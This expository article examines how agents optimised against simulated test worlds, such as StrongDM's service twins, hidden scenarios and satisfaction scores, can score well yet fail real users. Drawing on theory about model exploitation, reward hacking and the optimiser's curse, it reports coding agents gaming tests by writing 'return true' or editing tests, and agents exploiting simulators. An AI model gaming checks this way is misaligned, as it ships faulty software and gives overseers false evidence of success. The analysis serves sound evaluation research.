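# Surrogate world optimisation: when an agent satisfies a simulated test world but not its real users

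## Simulated services, hidden scenarios and satisfaction scores

Surrogate world optimisation means improving an AI agent, or the software an agent writes, according to its score in a simulated test world. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results. The simulated test world replaces real use while developers test or train the system. It usually includes copies of outside services, descriptions of what users want to do, programs that play the users, and a rule for scoring each attempt. In deployment, real people use the system with live services, and nobody can reset the consequences. Simulation is fast and fairly cheap, and mistakes in it harm no one. But a system that developers select for its score may come to rely on simplifications that hold only in the simulation, and then it will do worse for its users than the score suggests.

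In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), co-founder and then chief technology officer of StrongDM, described one such arrangement, which he called a software factory. StrongDM makes software that controls who inside a company may use which systems. In the factory, people must neither write nor review the code. They supply specifications and accounts of what users want, and coding agents write the program, run it in a simulated test world and revise it until the results are good enough. The team of three started in July 2025. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who visited them that October, reported that they were building software to manage user permissions across a set of connected services. He thought security software was the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed code. In March 2026 Delinea (2026),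 an identity-security company, announced that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. McCarthy now heads a company called Diffusion and, according to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched, works on software factories for high-consequence settings.

### Why the team gave up on tests

McCarthy's team began with the rule against hand-written code but no tests, and by his account did not get very far. They then added tests, which are usually short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. The coding agent began to take shortcuts. McCarthy singles out "return true", a line that makes a function return "true" for every input. For example, a function might be meant to decide whether a user may open a file. If the only test tries a user who has permission, a function containing just that line passes, even though it would let anyone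 open the file.

A broader test would have caught that trick. McCarthy also objected to where programmers normally keep tests. They keep them in the codebase, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit the tests. It can rewrite a failing test to match the code, or rewrite the code so that it passes trivially. In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Navan Chauhan, another of the team's three founders, recommends keeping the validator out of reach of whatever it validates. He attributes the cheating to optimisation exploiting a large loophole, the editable test, rather than to malice.

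The team's replacement was the scenario, an end-to-end account of something a user wants to do. One might begin, "A new employee joins the finance department and needs access to its spreadsheets." Scenarios describe externally visible outcomes without specifying how the code should reach them, so a language model can read a scenario, watch a run and judge whether the user got what they wanted. Willison traces the idea to the software-testing writer Cem Kaner, who described scenario testing in 2003.

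The team often stored its scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep back from training to check that a model has learned something general. An agent without access to the scenarios cannot edit them or tailor the code to their inputs. But the protection is incomplete. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the loop of building and testing runs until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing. Their results therefore still determine which version of the program is kept, and using them repeatedly in this way weakens the protection.

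### The satisfaction score

Much of what the team built had a language model inside it, and such software can behave differently on two runs with the same input. A test suite that either passes or fails suits it badly. McCarthy's team therefore moved to a fraction, which they called satisfaction:

satisfaction = (observed runs that would probably satisfy the user) ÷ (all observed runs, across all scenarios)

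McCarthy calls a run a "trajectory", meaning the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. The judge, the person or program that decides whether a run belongs in the numerator, is often a language model. The word "probably" matters because the judge estimates what a user would think without asking one.

A satisfaction score that pools all runs can also hide how failures are spread across scenarios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team runs ten scenarios a hundred times each and the judge approves 940 of the 1,000 runs, giving a score of 0.94. Every scenario may fail 6 times in 100, or nine may always succeed while the tenth fails 60 times in 100. In the second case, if the tenth scenario makes up a third of real use, the program satisfies customers only 80% of the time (a 60% failure rate on a third of uses is 20% overall), even if the judge makes no mistakes and everything else in the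 simulation is exact. The score needs to weight scenarios by real use, and those weights have to come from outside the simulation.

### What the copied services are for

StrongDM was building software that worked through other companies' products. The team made copies of six: Okta, which manages accounts and logins; Jira, which tracks tasks; Slack, a workplace chat service; and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. It called the collection its Digital Twin Universe. Each copy is a service twin, a program that imitates the outward behaviour of an outside service.

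Live services are awkward to test against because they limit how many requests a customer may send, charge for use, and have security systems that may flag heavy test traffic as an attack. McCarthy writes that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour on the twins and try out failures that would be dangerous or impossible to provoke on a live service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the twins are deterministic, so a developer can replay a run under exactly the same conditions, which helps in finding out what went wrong.

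Coding agents built the twins too. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's API (the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs) and had it write an imitation as a single self-contained program with a simple user interface. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, later explained that he aimed for complete compatibility with the most popular public client libraries for each service. A client library is ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with a service, so a twin that works with it must accept the same requests as the service and return answers in the same form. StrongDM also says that it added edge cases the team had observed, then compared each twin with the live service until it stopped finding differences.

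That procedure is sensible, but the comparison finds only the kinds of difference that somebody looks for. A client library tests the form of requests and answers, but it is a much weaker check on how long a service takes to act on a request, or how it behaves when two administrators change the same account at once. Chauhan's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* also aims for less than complete compatibility, describing its twins as "cheap stand-ins that fake just enough of the external behaviour to matter". Somebody has to decide which behaviour matters before the agents have written the software that will depend on it, and only an audit against the live service can show how good that decision was.

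The term "digital twin" usually means more than this. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value. The definition centres on a two-way interaction, in which data from the real system update the model and the model drives changes in the real system. For example, engineers might revise the model of an aircraft engine after each flight and use it to schedule maintenance.

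StrongDM's copies meet part of the committee's definition. They mimic behaviour, though only at the boundary where other programs connect, and they inform a decision of value, which is whether a program is ready. They do not meet the two-way condition, because StrongDM describes comparison with the live service as a stage in building a twin rather than a continuing feed of data, and nothing that happens in the Okta twin is meant to change Okta. In the committee's terms they are simulations, and it formally found that a digital twin is more than simulation and modelling. The committee accepts that other fields will use other definitions, so StrongDM is not misusing the word. Without a continuing feed, though, when Okta or Slack changes its behaviour, the copy stays out of date until somebody notices. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* lists this slow drift among the ways a factory fails.

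### Four substitutions

A satisfaction score from such a factory is a measurement of real use with four of its parts replaced.

| In real use | In the simulated test world | One way they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The live service | A service twin | The twin applies a change at once, the live service some minutes later |
| Everything users try to do | A set of scenarios | Customers often do something that no scenario describes |
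| The person | A user simulator | The simulated user states the request clearly and never gives up halfway |
| The user's own verdict | A judge | The judge approves a run that the user would have complained about |

A user simulator is a program, usually a language model, that plays the part of the user. Willison published a picture of StrongDM's simulator at work. In it, about nine simulated new employees introduce themselves in the Slack twin within 80 seconds, all using the same sentence pattern with different names and skills, which real new employees would not do. Whether a substitution like this is harmless depends on what the software does with the part replaced. The wording of a greeting may make no difference to a program that grants permissions, but it could make a large difference to one that must work out what somebody needs from a vague message.

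Running more simulations does not fix any of the four. Thousands of runs an hour shrink the random error in the score, so a developer can be confident that it is 0.94 and not 0.91, but they do not change the difference between what the score measures and what users would experience.

### The assumptions inside a twin

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what a system is supposed to achieve, has a distinction that helps show where a service twin enters the argument. In their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course definitions taken from the paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. Zave writes in her own summary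 that the environment is the only thing that matters where requirements are concerned. People want a program for the change it will make in the world.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the relation to software that agents write. Let R be the requirement, S the specification of what the program should do, W the assumptions about the world in which it will run, and P the program. A correct development then satisfies two conditions:

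S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

The first condition is that the specification and the assumptions about the world (W) together imply the requirement. The second is that the program meets the specification. A program can meet its specification and still fail its users if W is false.

In a simulated test world, the twin supplies W. Nobody has to write down "the identity service applies changes immediately", because a twin that applies changes immediately makes the statement true in every run. A successful run shows that P gives R in the twin's world, at least for the scenarios tried. For deployment, P must give R in the live service's world. That follows from the test result if every fact about the twin that the program relies on is also true of the live service. This condition is weaker than perfect fidelity, since the twin may be wrong about anything the program does not rely on.

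This demand is hard to check in StrongDM's case, however. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a trained model, an opaque object whose correctness people infer only from its external behaviour. If nobody reads the code, nobody can list the facts it relies on. Sion and April call the distance between W and production the model gap, and they hold that verification alone cannot close it. They propose revising the assumptions in light of evidence from live operation and listing in every test report what the test environment did not model.

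### An invented example: removing a departing employee's access

In an invented example, a company uses a small tool to remove access when somebody leaves. The tool sends a request to the identity service to disable the person's account, waits for the service to accept the request, and then posts "Access removed" in the security team's chat channel. The requirement R is that the former employee can no longer get in once the message appears. The specification S is that sequence of steps.

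A coding agent writes the tool against twins of both services. The identity twin keeps its accounts in memory, so it disables an account the instant it accepts the request. A held-out scenario describes an employee who leaves on a Friday afternoon. In each run, the tool sends the request and posts the message, and then a simulated former employee tries to log in and fails. The judge sees a correct message and a refused login, and approves the run. After 1,000 such runs, satisfaction is 1.0.

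The live identity service accepts the request at once but queues it and carries it out up to ten minutes later. The tool posts its message two seconds after the request, as specified. The security team reads it and turns to other work, but the former employee can still download files until the request is carried out. P satisfies S in both worlds, but R holds only in the twin, because the assumption that acceptance means completion is false for the live service.

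Adding more scenarios or hiding them better would not have exposed the fault. Scenarios about a contractor or a dismissed administrator would run on the same twin and inherit the same assumption. The agent has not cheated either, as it would by writing "return true" to pass a test. It might at first have written a more careful tool that checks repeatedly until a login fails and only then posts the message. On the twin, the login always fails on the first check, so the extra code never changes an outcome, and an agent asked to simplify the program could delete it without failing any runs.

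Once the twin's builders know about the delay, they can easily fix the twin by making it wait for a random time before it disables the account. The tool then fails in simulation, which gives the agent a reason to write the careful version. A twin can even be better than the live service for testing long delays, because the developer can produce them at will. But it cannot reveal a delay that its builders never learned about.

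### Improving the software or improving the agent

In the example, as at StrongDM, the score guides improvements to a piece of software. A coding agent proposes versions, the simulated test world scores them, and the selected version goes to the users, who may never deal with the agent. Any false assumption ends up in the code, which stays the same from one day to the next, and an engineer who read it could in principle find the missing wait.

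Developers can also use the score to train the agent. For example, an assistant for the company's IT department might remove access on request, choosing its own steps each time. Its developers could let it practise on the twins and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Because of the same instant update in the twin, the assistant would learn to announce success as soon as a service accepts a request. No line of code would contain this habit, and the assistant might carry it over to tasks and services that the simulation never included.

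The two cases call for different evidence. An experiment where a coding agent games the tests for one program does not show that training an assistant on simulated users makes it worse with real ones, and a failure of the trained assistant is weak evidence about code. Some cases are mixed. StrongDM's products, for example, contained language models, so its users could encounter both agent-written code and a model's choices at run time.

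### Do the builder and the judge share blind spots?

Two days after McCarthy's account appeared, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticised the design as circular. The post argues that having a second person test a program is useful because they bring different assumptions and make different mistakes. That difference shrinks when language models both write the code and decide whether it works, and both may overlook the same thing. More varied scenarios reduce the risk but don't remove it. The post also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. On this view, the agents are working to score well on a test that represents satisfied users, "return true" was a crude result of that, and subtler ones will be harder to catch.

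StrongDM used a model as judge because it had excluded human review and needed a way to validate code without reading it. Many of its software's outputs were also free text or open-ended actions, and comparing these with a fixed answer would have rejected good outputs along with bad ones. The company's blog says people still define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. The Stanford post is inconsistent, describing people curating the scenarios but later stating that no human wrote the test. McCarthy's account includes an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models drafted at least some of them and people selected and shaped the results. Human selection brings in assumptions from outside the models, but people do not judge each of the several thousand runs an hour.

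It is hard to establish how closely the builder and the judge were related, because StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running list of the models the team uses for each job, has no entry for the satisfaction judge. In June 2026 the team made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its default for code and moved the orchestration of quality checks from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to the same model. This at least makes the worry realistic, since one model was then the default for both building and part of the checking. By late September the assignments were more mixed, with GPT-5.6 Sol used for quality checks and Opus 5.5 for security review and frontend architecture.

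The experiment by Sion and April gives little support for using a different model as the judge. They planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the building agent's own tests with those of a separate verifier. A verifier that started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though it was occasionally wrong about what the correct output should be. Using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection further. One reading is that most of the benefit comes from keeping the checker away from the builder's reasoning, which would support StrongDM's use of hidden scenarios. Another is that models from different companies miss the same faults, which would support the Stanford criticism. Three services are too few to decide between these readings, and the study measured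 agreement with a written specification, whereas a satisfaction judge has to estimate what a user would think. Independent human work can have the same problem. Sion and April cite the classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of one program failed in correlated ways.

The criticism applies to the simulated services as well as the judge. At StrongDM, agents wrote both the twins and the software, working largely from the services' public documentation. If the documentation doesn't mention a delay, the agent that builds the twin will probably leave it out and the agent that writes the access-removal tool will probably not allow for it, so the two errors match and every run succeeds. A careful human judge would approve those runs too, because in the simulation the message is correct and the login fails. Replacing the judge corrects mistakes about what happened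 in the simulation, but somebody has to compare the simulation with the live service to find mistakes about the service itself.

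## Theory: how an imperfect simulation can rank agents wrongly

A mistake in a service twin matters most when it changes which version of a program, or which agent, gets the best score. If a twin took ten points off every version's score, the developer would underestimate the software but still choose the right version. In the access-removal example, the tool that skips the login check scores the same on the twin as the careful one. If the judge also gave a little credit for speed, the careless tool would win in simulation, even though the careful one serves the security team better. Mathematical work on learning agents helps show when such reversals must exist, how large they can be and how likely a search is to encounter one.

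### States, actions and policies

The theory treats a world as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. For the access tool, the state records whether the account is active, queued for removal or disabled, and whether the message has gone out. The actions are to send the request, try a login, wait, or post the message. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Sending the request for an active account disables it with probability 1 on the twin, but queues it for removal on the live service. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. These probabilities are mostly 0 or 1 for an ordinary program, but may be anything in between for a language model.

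Each step also brings a numerical reward. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it earns on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent that earned 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). This total is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.9, it is 10.

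A simulated test world fits this description quite well. The service twins and the user simulator supply the transition rule, since the simulated user's next message is part of the next state. The judge supplies the reward, and the scenarios supply the starting states.

### Model exploitation

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, compare two worlds that have the same states, actions, rewards and starting conditions but different transition rules. Here one is the real world and the other the simulation. The pair is exploitable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, for which

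J_real(π) > J_real(π′)  and  J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

So π is better in real use but π′ is better in simulation, and a developer who compared them in simulation would pick the worse policy. A tie in either world does not count. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, whereas earlier theory mostly measured how far simulated values were from real ones. Even small errors in a simulation can reverse the order, though it can also survive large ones.

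Their main theorem is that, apart from two uninteresting cases, a pair of worlds is exploitable if the policies under consideration include an open set, meaning a region where slightly raising or lowering the probability of any action in any state gives another policy in the region. In the first excluded case, every policy has the same value in one of the worlds, so there is nothing to rank. In the second, the two worlds rank all the policies identically.

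The proof rests on a geometric picture. Think of each action probability as a dial. At any setting of the dials, the gradient of J_sim is the direction that raises the simulated value fastest, and J_real has a gradient of its own. In an invented example, an IT assistant has two dials. Turning the first makes it explain its actions more often, and turning the second makes it check more often that a change took effect. Per notch, the effects are:

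| | One notch more explaining | One notch more checking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated value | +2 | +1 |
| Real value | +1 | +2 |

Turning up either dial alone helps in both worlds. But turning explaining up one notch and checking down one notch raises the simulated value by 1 and lowers the real value by 1. If the developer moves one copy of the original assistant a small step in that direction and another copy a small step in the opposite direction, the first is better in simulation and the second is better in reality, which makes them a reversed pair. The same construction works wherever some small change helps in one world and hurts in the other, and such a change exists unless the two gradients point in the same direction.

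Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the gradients cannot point the same way among all sensible policies and diverge only among silly ones. In a finite world, the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients line up throughout even a small region, they line up everywhere, and the two rankings are identical. The theorem therefore still holds if we consider only policies within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open regions.

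### How it differs from reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had earlier given a definition of the same form, but they kept the world fixed and varied the reward. They call a true reward and its proxy hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans, though it ties some that the owner would distinguish. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second plan.

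In a simulated test world, reward hacking comes from errors in the judge, while model exploitation comes from errors in the twins or simulated users. A program that passes a test with "return true" exploits the scoring rule. The access-removal tool gets an undeserved score because of an error in the twin.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackable pairs are unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open set, with the same two exceptions. Their argument relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward (doubling every reward doubles the value). The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because an early change affects every state that follows, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the gradient argument, which yields the theorem about rewards as a special case.

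They also show that for any pair of policies that a faulty transition rule reverses, one can write a faulty reward that reverses the same pair in the real world, but not vice versa. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing the left button in any state, and a bad judge rewards pressing the right button instead. The judge reverses the order of "always left" and "always right", but no error in the transition rule could, because the true reward doesn't depend on where a button leads. Even perfect twins would therefore not fix every failure of a bad judge.

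The main theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as ten finished versions of a program. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always has some inexact but useful proxy without reversals, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition missing from that statement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for transition rules, and they give a counterexample with three policies. Whatever the transition rule, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing and the third falls between, so every simulation ranks the three correctly. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that reversals are inevitable on short lists. A team with ten versions can find out whether its simulation ranks them correctly only by trying them in both the simulated and the real world.

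### The safe horizon

The theorem counts a reversal of any size, however trivial. To separate small ones from serious ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance ε. A pair of worlds is ε-exploitable if some π beats π′ by more than ε in reality while π′ beats π by more than ε in simulation. They then prove that no such pair of policies exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

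H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here H is the safe horizon, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the error in the transition rule. For each state and action, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state, and δ is the largest of these errors. It is 0 when the transition rules are identical and 1 when, for at least one state and action, they have no possible next state in common.

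Suppose the developer tolerates a reversal of ε = 1, the most reward a single step can bring. The formula then reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ, which gives a horizon of 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. Making the simulation a hundred times more accurate therefore lengthens the horizon only about tenfold. For an agent that works through 501 steps, the simulation's error would have to be at most 0.000004.

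A small example shows that the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. A service is either working, which earns 1 per step, or permanently broken, which earns nothing. In reality, method A never breaks it and method B breaks it with probability 0.01 at each step, but the simulation has the two methods swapped, so a developer who trusts it chooses B. At an effective horizon of 11, A is really worth 11 and B is worth 10, so the developer loses exactly 1. At a horizon of 101, A is worth 101 and B is worth 50.5, so the developer loses half the value, even though the simulated probabilities are off by only one percentage point per step.

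The bound is severe partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the total available reward grows. If the developer instead tolerates a reversal of a tenth of that total, the same bound allows about 12 steps at an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 at an error of 0.0001. For long tasks, the choice between a fixed tolerance and one proportional to the total reward therefore matters a good deal.

In a service twin, a single wrong response can raise δ to 1. After a removal request, the twin's next state ("disabled") and the live service's ("queued") have nothing in common, so δ is 1 even if the twin is perfect in every other respect. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, or two steps for a tolerance of 1. Twins that always respond in the same way are likely to have all-or-nothing errors like this, so the guarantee is of little use for them.

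But the guarantee is also pessimistic, because δ depends on the worst state and action, even if no agent ever reaches them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues built three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10 and compared the largest actual reversals with the bound. In one example, with δ = 0.81, the bound allowed a reversal of 8.79, and the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, with δ = 0.64, the bound was 8.52 and the largest actual reversal was 4.35. The example with the smaller transition error had the larger reversal, which suggests that where an error occurs can matter more than its size.

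### What selection does to the best score

The chance that a developer will choose badly depends on the search, and neither the theorem nor the safe horizon gives it. The simplest search is to score many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the winner will on average perform worse than its score predicts, even if no individual score is biased upwards. Errors raise some candidates' scores and lower others', and candidates whose scores were raised are more likely to win.

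*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof that compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's, and its true quality is no higher, so its error (score minus true quality) is at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, the truly best candidate's error averages zero, so the winner's average error is at least zero.

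Suppose the true quality of 100 candidates varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulation adds an error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 3 points. If quality and error are normal and independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24 points. The largest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is on average about 10.6 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of this lead. The winner's true quality is therefore about 5.3 points above the mean on average, and the other 5.3 points are simulation error that won't carry over to deployment.

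The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates. All figures are points above the average candidate.

| Candidates | Best score | True quality of the winner | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

Selection still works here, even though the chosen agent does worse with real users than in simulation. With 100 candidates, the simulation puts about 1,240 of the 4,950 pairs, or a quarter, in the wrong order, yet the developer still gains 5.3 of the 7.5 points available. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that a naive estimate is too optimistic, not that the optimiser makes bad decisions. Adding candidates keeps improving the true result, but it also widens the gap between the simulated and true scores.

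The disappointment is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates with equally spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 when the three are equally good, 0.54 when neighbours differ by 1 and 0.21 when they differ by 2. The original figures for the last two were 0.22 and 0.05, so the effect fades much more slowly than first reported. Errors that the candidates share matter less. If a twin is too lenient to everyone by the same amount, all the scores are too high, but picking the highest scorer doesn't add to the excess.

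Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with prior knowledge. In the example, this halves the winner's forecast lead from 10.6 points to 5.3. When candidates have errors of different sizes, the adjustment can also change the choice. Suppose one candidate relies heavily on a doubtful twin and leads by 10 points with an error of 6, while another leads by 6 points with an error of 3. The adjustment reduces the first candidate's forecast lead to 2 points and the second's to 3, so the second now ranks higher. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. The simulation cannot supply them, so the developer needs results from real use for at least some of the candidates.

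The calculation also favours simulation by assuming normal errors, which are rarely enormous. Suppose instead that one candidate in a hundred finds by chance a flaw in the twin that adds 40 points to its score and nothing to its quality. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has found the flaw, and that candidate will almost certainly win although its quality is probably ordinary. Training on the score makes this more likely because each update strengthens whatever raised the score, so an agent rewarded for partly exploiting a flaw learns to exploit it further. Researchers have seen a game-playing agent exploit its learned world in this way, and agents exploit simulated users. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from experiments on imperfect rewards in which the proxy and true rewards first rise together. The true reward then collapses while the proxy keeps rising,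 so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

### When people change in response to the system

So far we have assumed that the real world has one fixed transition rule, which a good enough simulation could in principle match. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption fails when the world contains people who respond to policy. Economists were estimating from past data how households and firms behaved and using the estimates to predict the effects of a new government policy, but that behaviour was partly a response to the old policy. Lucas concluded, in a passage quoted by the economists Marcellino and Salmon, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". For example, governments could not simply use the historical link between inflation and unemployment to lower unemployment by raising inflation, because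 people came to expect the inflation.

A user simulator built from records of how people used an earlier system has the same problem. Suppose that when the company removed access by hand, the security team tried a login after every removal. A simulator based on those records would include this check, which would catch the ten-minute delay. But after the new tool has posted a few hundred correct-looking messages, the real team stops checking. The simulated users were accurate when the developers built them, but the tool has since changed how the real users behave. Formally, the real transition rule now depends on the policy, so each candidate has to be tested with users who behave as they would after using it.

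How much this matters varies. The economists Estrella and Fuhrer describe a mechanism in which people look ahead and can observe that the policy has changed. Somebody who uses a service once a year may never notice a change, and a chat service's API does not form expectations. Marcellino and Salmon remark that many economists ignore the critique and so, by default, apparently regard it as irrelevant. Users' responses can also help the developer, as when users learn to phrase their requests more clearly. Economists who took the critique seriously built models in which people have stable goals and work out new behaviour for each policy. The equivalent here would be simulated users who remember past encounters and adapt, although somebody would still have to check whether they adapt as real people do.

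### How far the theorem reaches

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will visit both policies or that the difference between them will matter to anyone. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limit of their own work, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The definitions are also symmetric, so they include cases where the simulation undervalues an excellent policy that no search would have found. Skalse and colleagues consider these much less worrying than cases where a bad policy gets a high score.

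The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can observe which state it is in. The access-removal tool cannot observe the identity service's queue, and an assistant cannot observe what its user really wants, so neither meets the second assumption. Hidden information is unlikely to make simulations safer, but the theorem does not cover such worlds, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave to future work.

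The theorem requires an open set of policies, but the policies a trained language model can reach do not contain one. The model has billions of adjustable weights but vastly more possible conversations, so it cannot adjust its behaviour in each conversation independently, and its reachable policies form only a thin slice of the space of all policies. On such a slice, an imperfect simulation can rank every policy correctly. In one of the three-state examples, the simulation is a blurred version of the real world, with a transition error of 0.14, yet it makes no ranking errors along a line of policies that have only one adjustable probability. Real agents can still be misranked, because the gradient argument also applies to the model's weights, and a reversed pair exists wherever the simulated and real gradients point in different directions. Whether they do depends on the particular agent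 and simulation, and cannot be determined in advance from the theorem.

### What an imperfect simulation is still good for

A simulation can leave out a lot without changing any ranking. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulation without the static would poorly predict what a camera records, but it gives every policy its correct value if the static doesn't affect the task. They distinguish several standards of fidelity. The strictest requires the whole course of events to match, a weaker one requires only that each policy has the right value, and the weakest requires only that the best achievable value is right. They reject the weakest because two worlds can offer the same best value in quite different ways. The middle standard is the useful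 one for a service twin.

High average accuracy does not ensure that a simulator ranks agents correctly. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They propose building simulators through a contest in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other corrects the simulator for that policy. They report that this cut prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and that policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. However, their test was a controlled two-dimensional problem that did not include anything like an office full of people. The contest also needs real-world data, and developers use simulation to reduce their need for it.

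Large differences in score are more trustworthy than small ones. Suppose the simulation never misstates a policy's value by more than 1 point. If one policy leads another by more than 2 points in simulation, it must also be ahead in reality, because the two errors together can account for at most 2 points. A developer could then use the simulation to rule out clearly worse candidates and save real trials for those with similar scores. This depends on a credible limit on the error, and an undiscovered flaw such as the identity service's delay would invalidate that limit.

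Some evidence suggests that such flaws are predictable. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) study learned simulations that generate realistic-looking sequences but diverge from what would really happen. They hypothesise that these errors concentrate in situations the training data rarely covers. They collected new data where their predictors indicated likely errors, and adapted a simulation to entirely unseen environments with as few as 50 real runs. The result may not apply directly to service twins, which coding agents write from documentation rather than learn from recorded data. The nearest equivalent would be to compare the twin with the live service first where the documentation is vague or missing.

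## Statistics: what hiding scenarios protects and how repeated use weakens it

A satisfaction score can be wrong even about the simulation that produced it. A developer scores each version of a program on perhaps a few hundred scenarios, and the version may succeed on those more often than on others that the same people and models could have written. The gap between the score and real use therefore has two parts:

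score − real success rate = (score − simulated success rate) + (simulated success rate − real success rate)

The simulated success rate is the average over all such scenarios, run on the same twins with the same judge. Hiding the scenarios helps keep the first difference small but has no effect on the second, which comes from errors in the twins, the simulated users and the judge.

### What a hidden set can and cannot catch

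Suppose that in one scenario Maria Lopez leaves the company, and the access-removal tool must disable her two accounts. The builder, the agent that writes the tool, can read this scenario. The builder might write code that finds every account belonging to a person, or code that looks for Maria's two account names. Both versions pass, but the second would fail a hidden scenario about another employee with two accounts.

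Sion and April call the loss from such shortcuts the evaluation gap. They define it as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes hidden tests of the same specification. A finite set of tests covers few of the possible inputs, so many more programs pass the tests than meet the specification, and a builder that may stop as soon as its program passes has no incentive to check which kind it has written. They argue that hiding the tests closes this gap. But hidden tests can't catch a misreading of the specification if they are based on the same misreading. For example, a model might take "remove access" to mean blocking logins, and forget the links through which a former employee can still open shared files. If the same model drafts the hidden scenarios and writes the code, the tool will pass every scenario despite this flaw.

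For example, a tool might have Maria's account names written into its code and make no allowance for the identity service's ten-minute delay. The table shows which of these two faults each kind of test can expose.

| | Builder can read the cases | Builder cannot read the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conditions | Neither fault | The written-in names |
| Real conditions | The delay | Both faults |

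A visible test under real conditions might rehearse removing two test accounts in Maria's name on the live identity service. The test reveals the delay even though the builder knows exactly what it will involve. A developer who cannot afford hidden trials on live services may therefore learn more from a few visible live trials than from another thousand simulations. All four kinds of test miss situations that nobody thought to include, although statistical methods can estimate how common those situations are.

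### The margin of error for versions fixed in advance

How far can a score on hidden scenarios stray from the simulated success rate by chance? Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard answer for k candidates that nobody has adjusted in the light of the hidden cases. If the n hidden scenarios are independent draws, the probability that at least one candidate's score is wrong by more than ε is at most

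2k · exp(−2ε²n)

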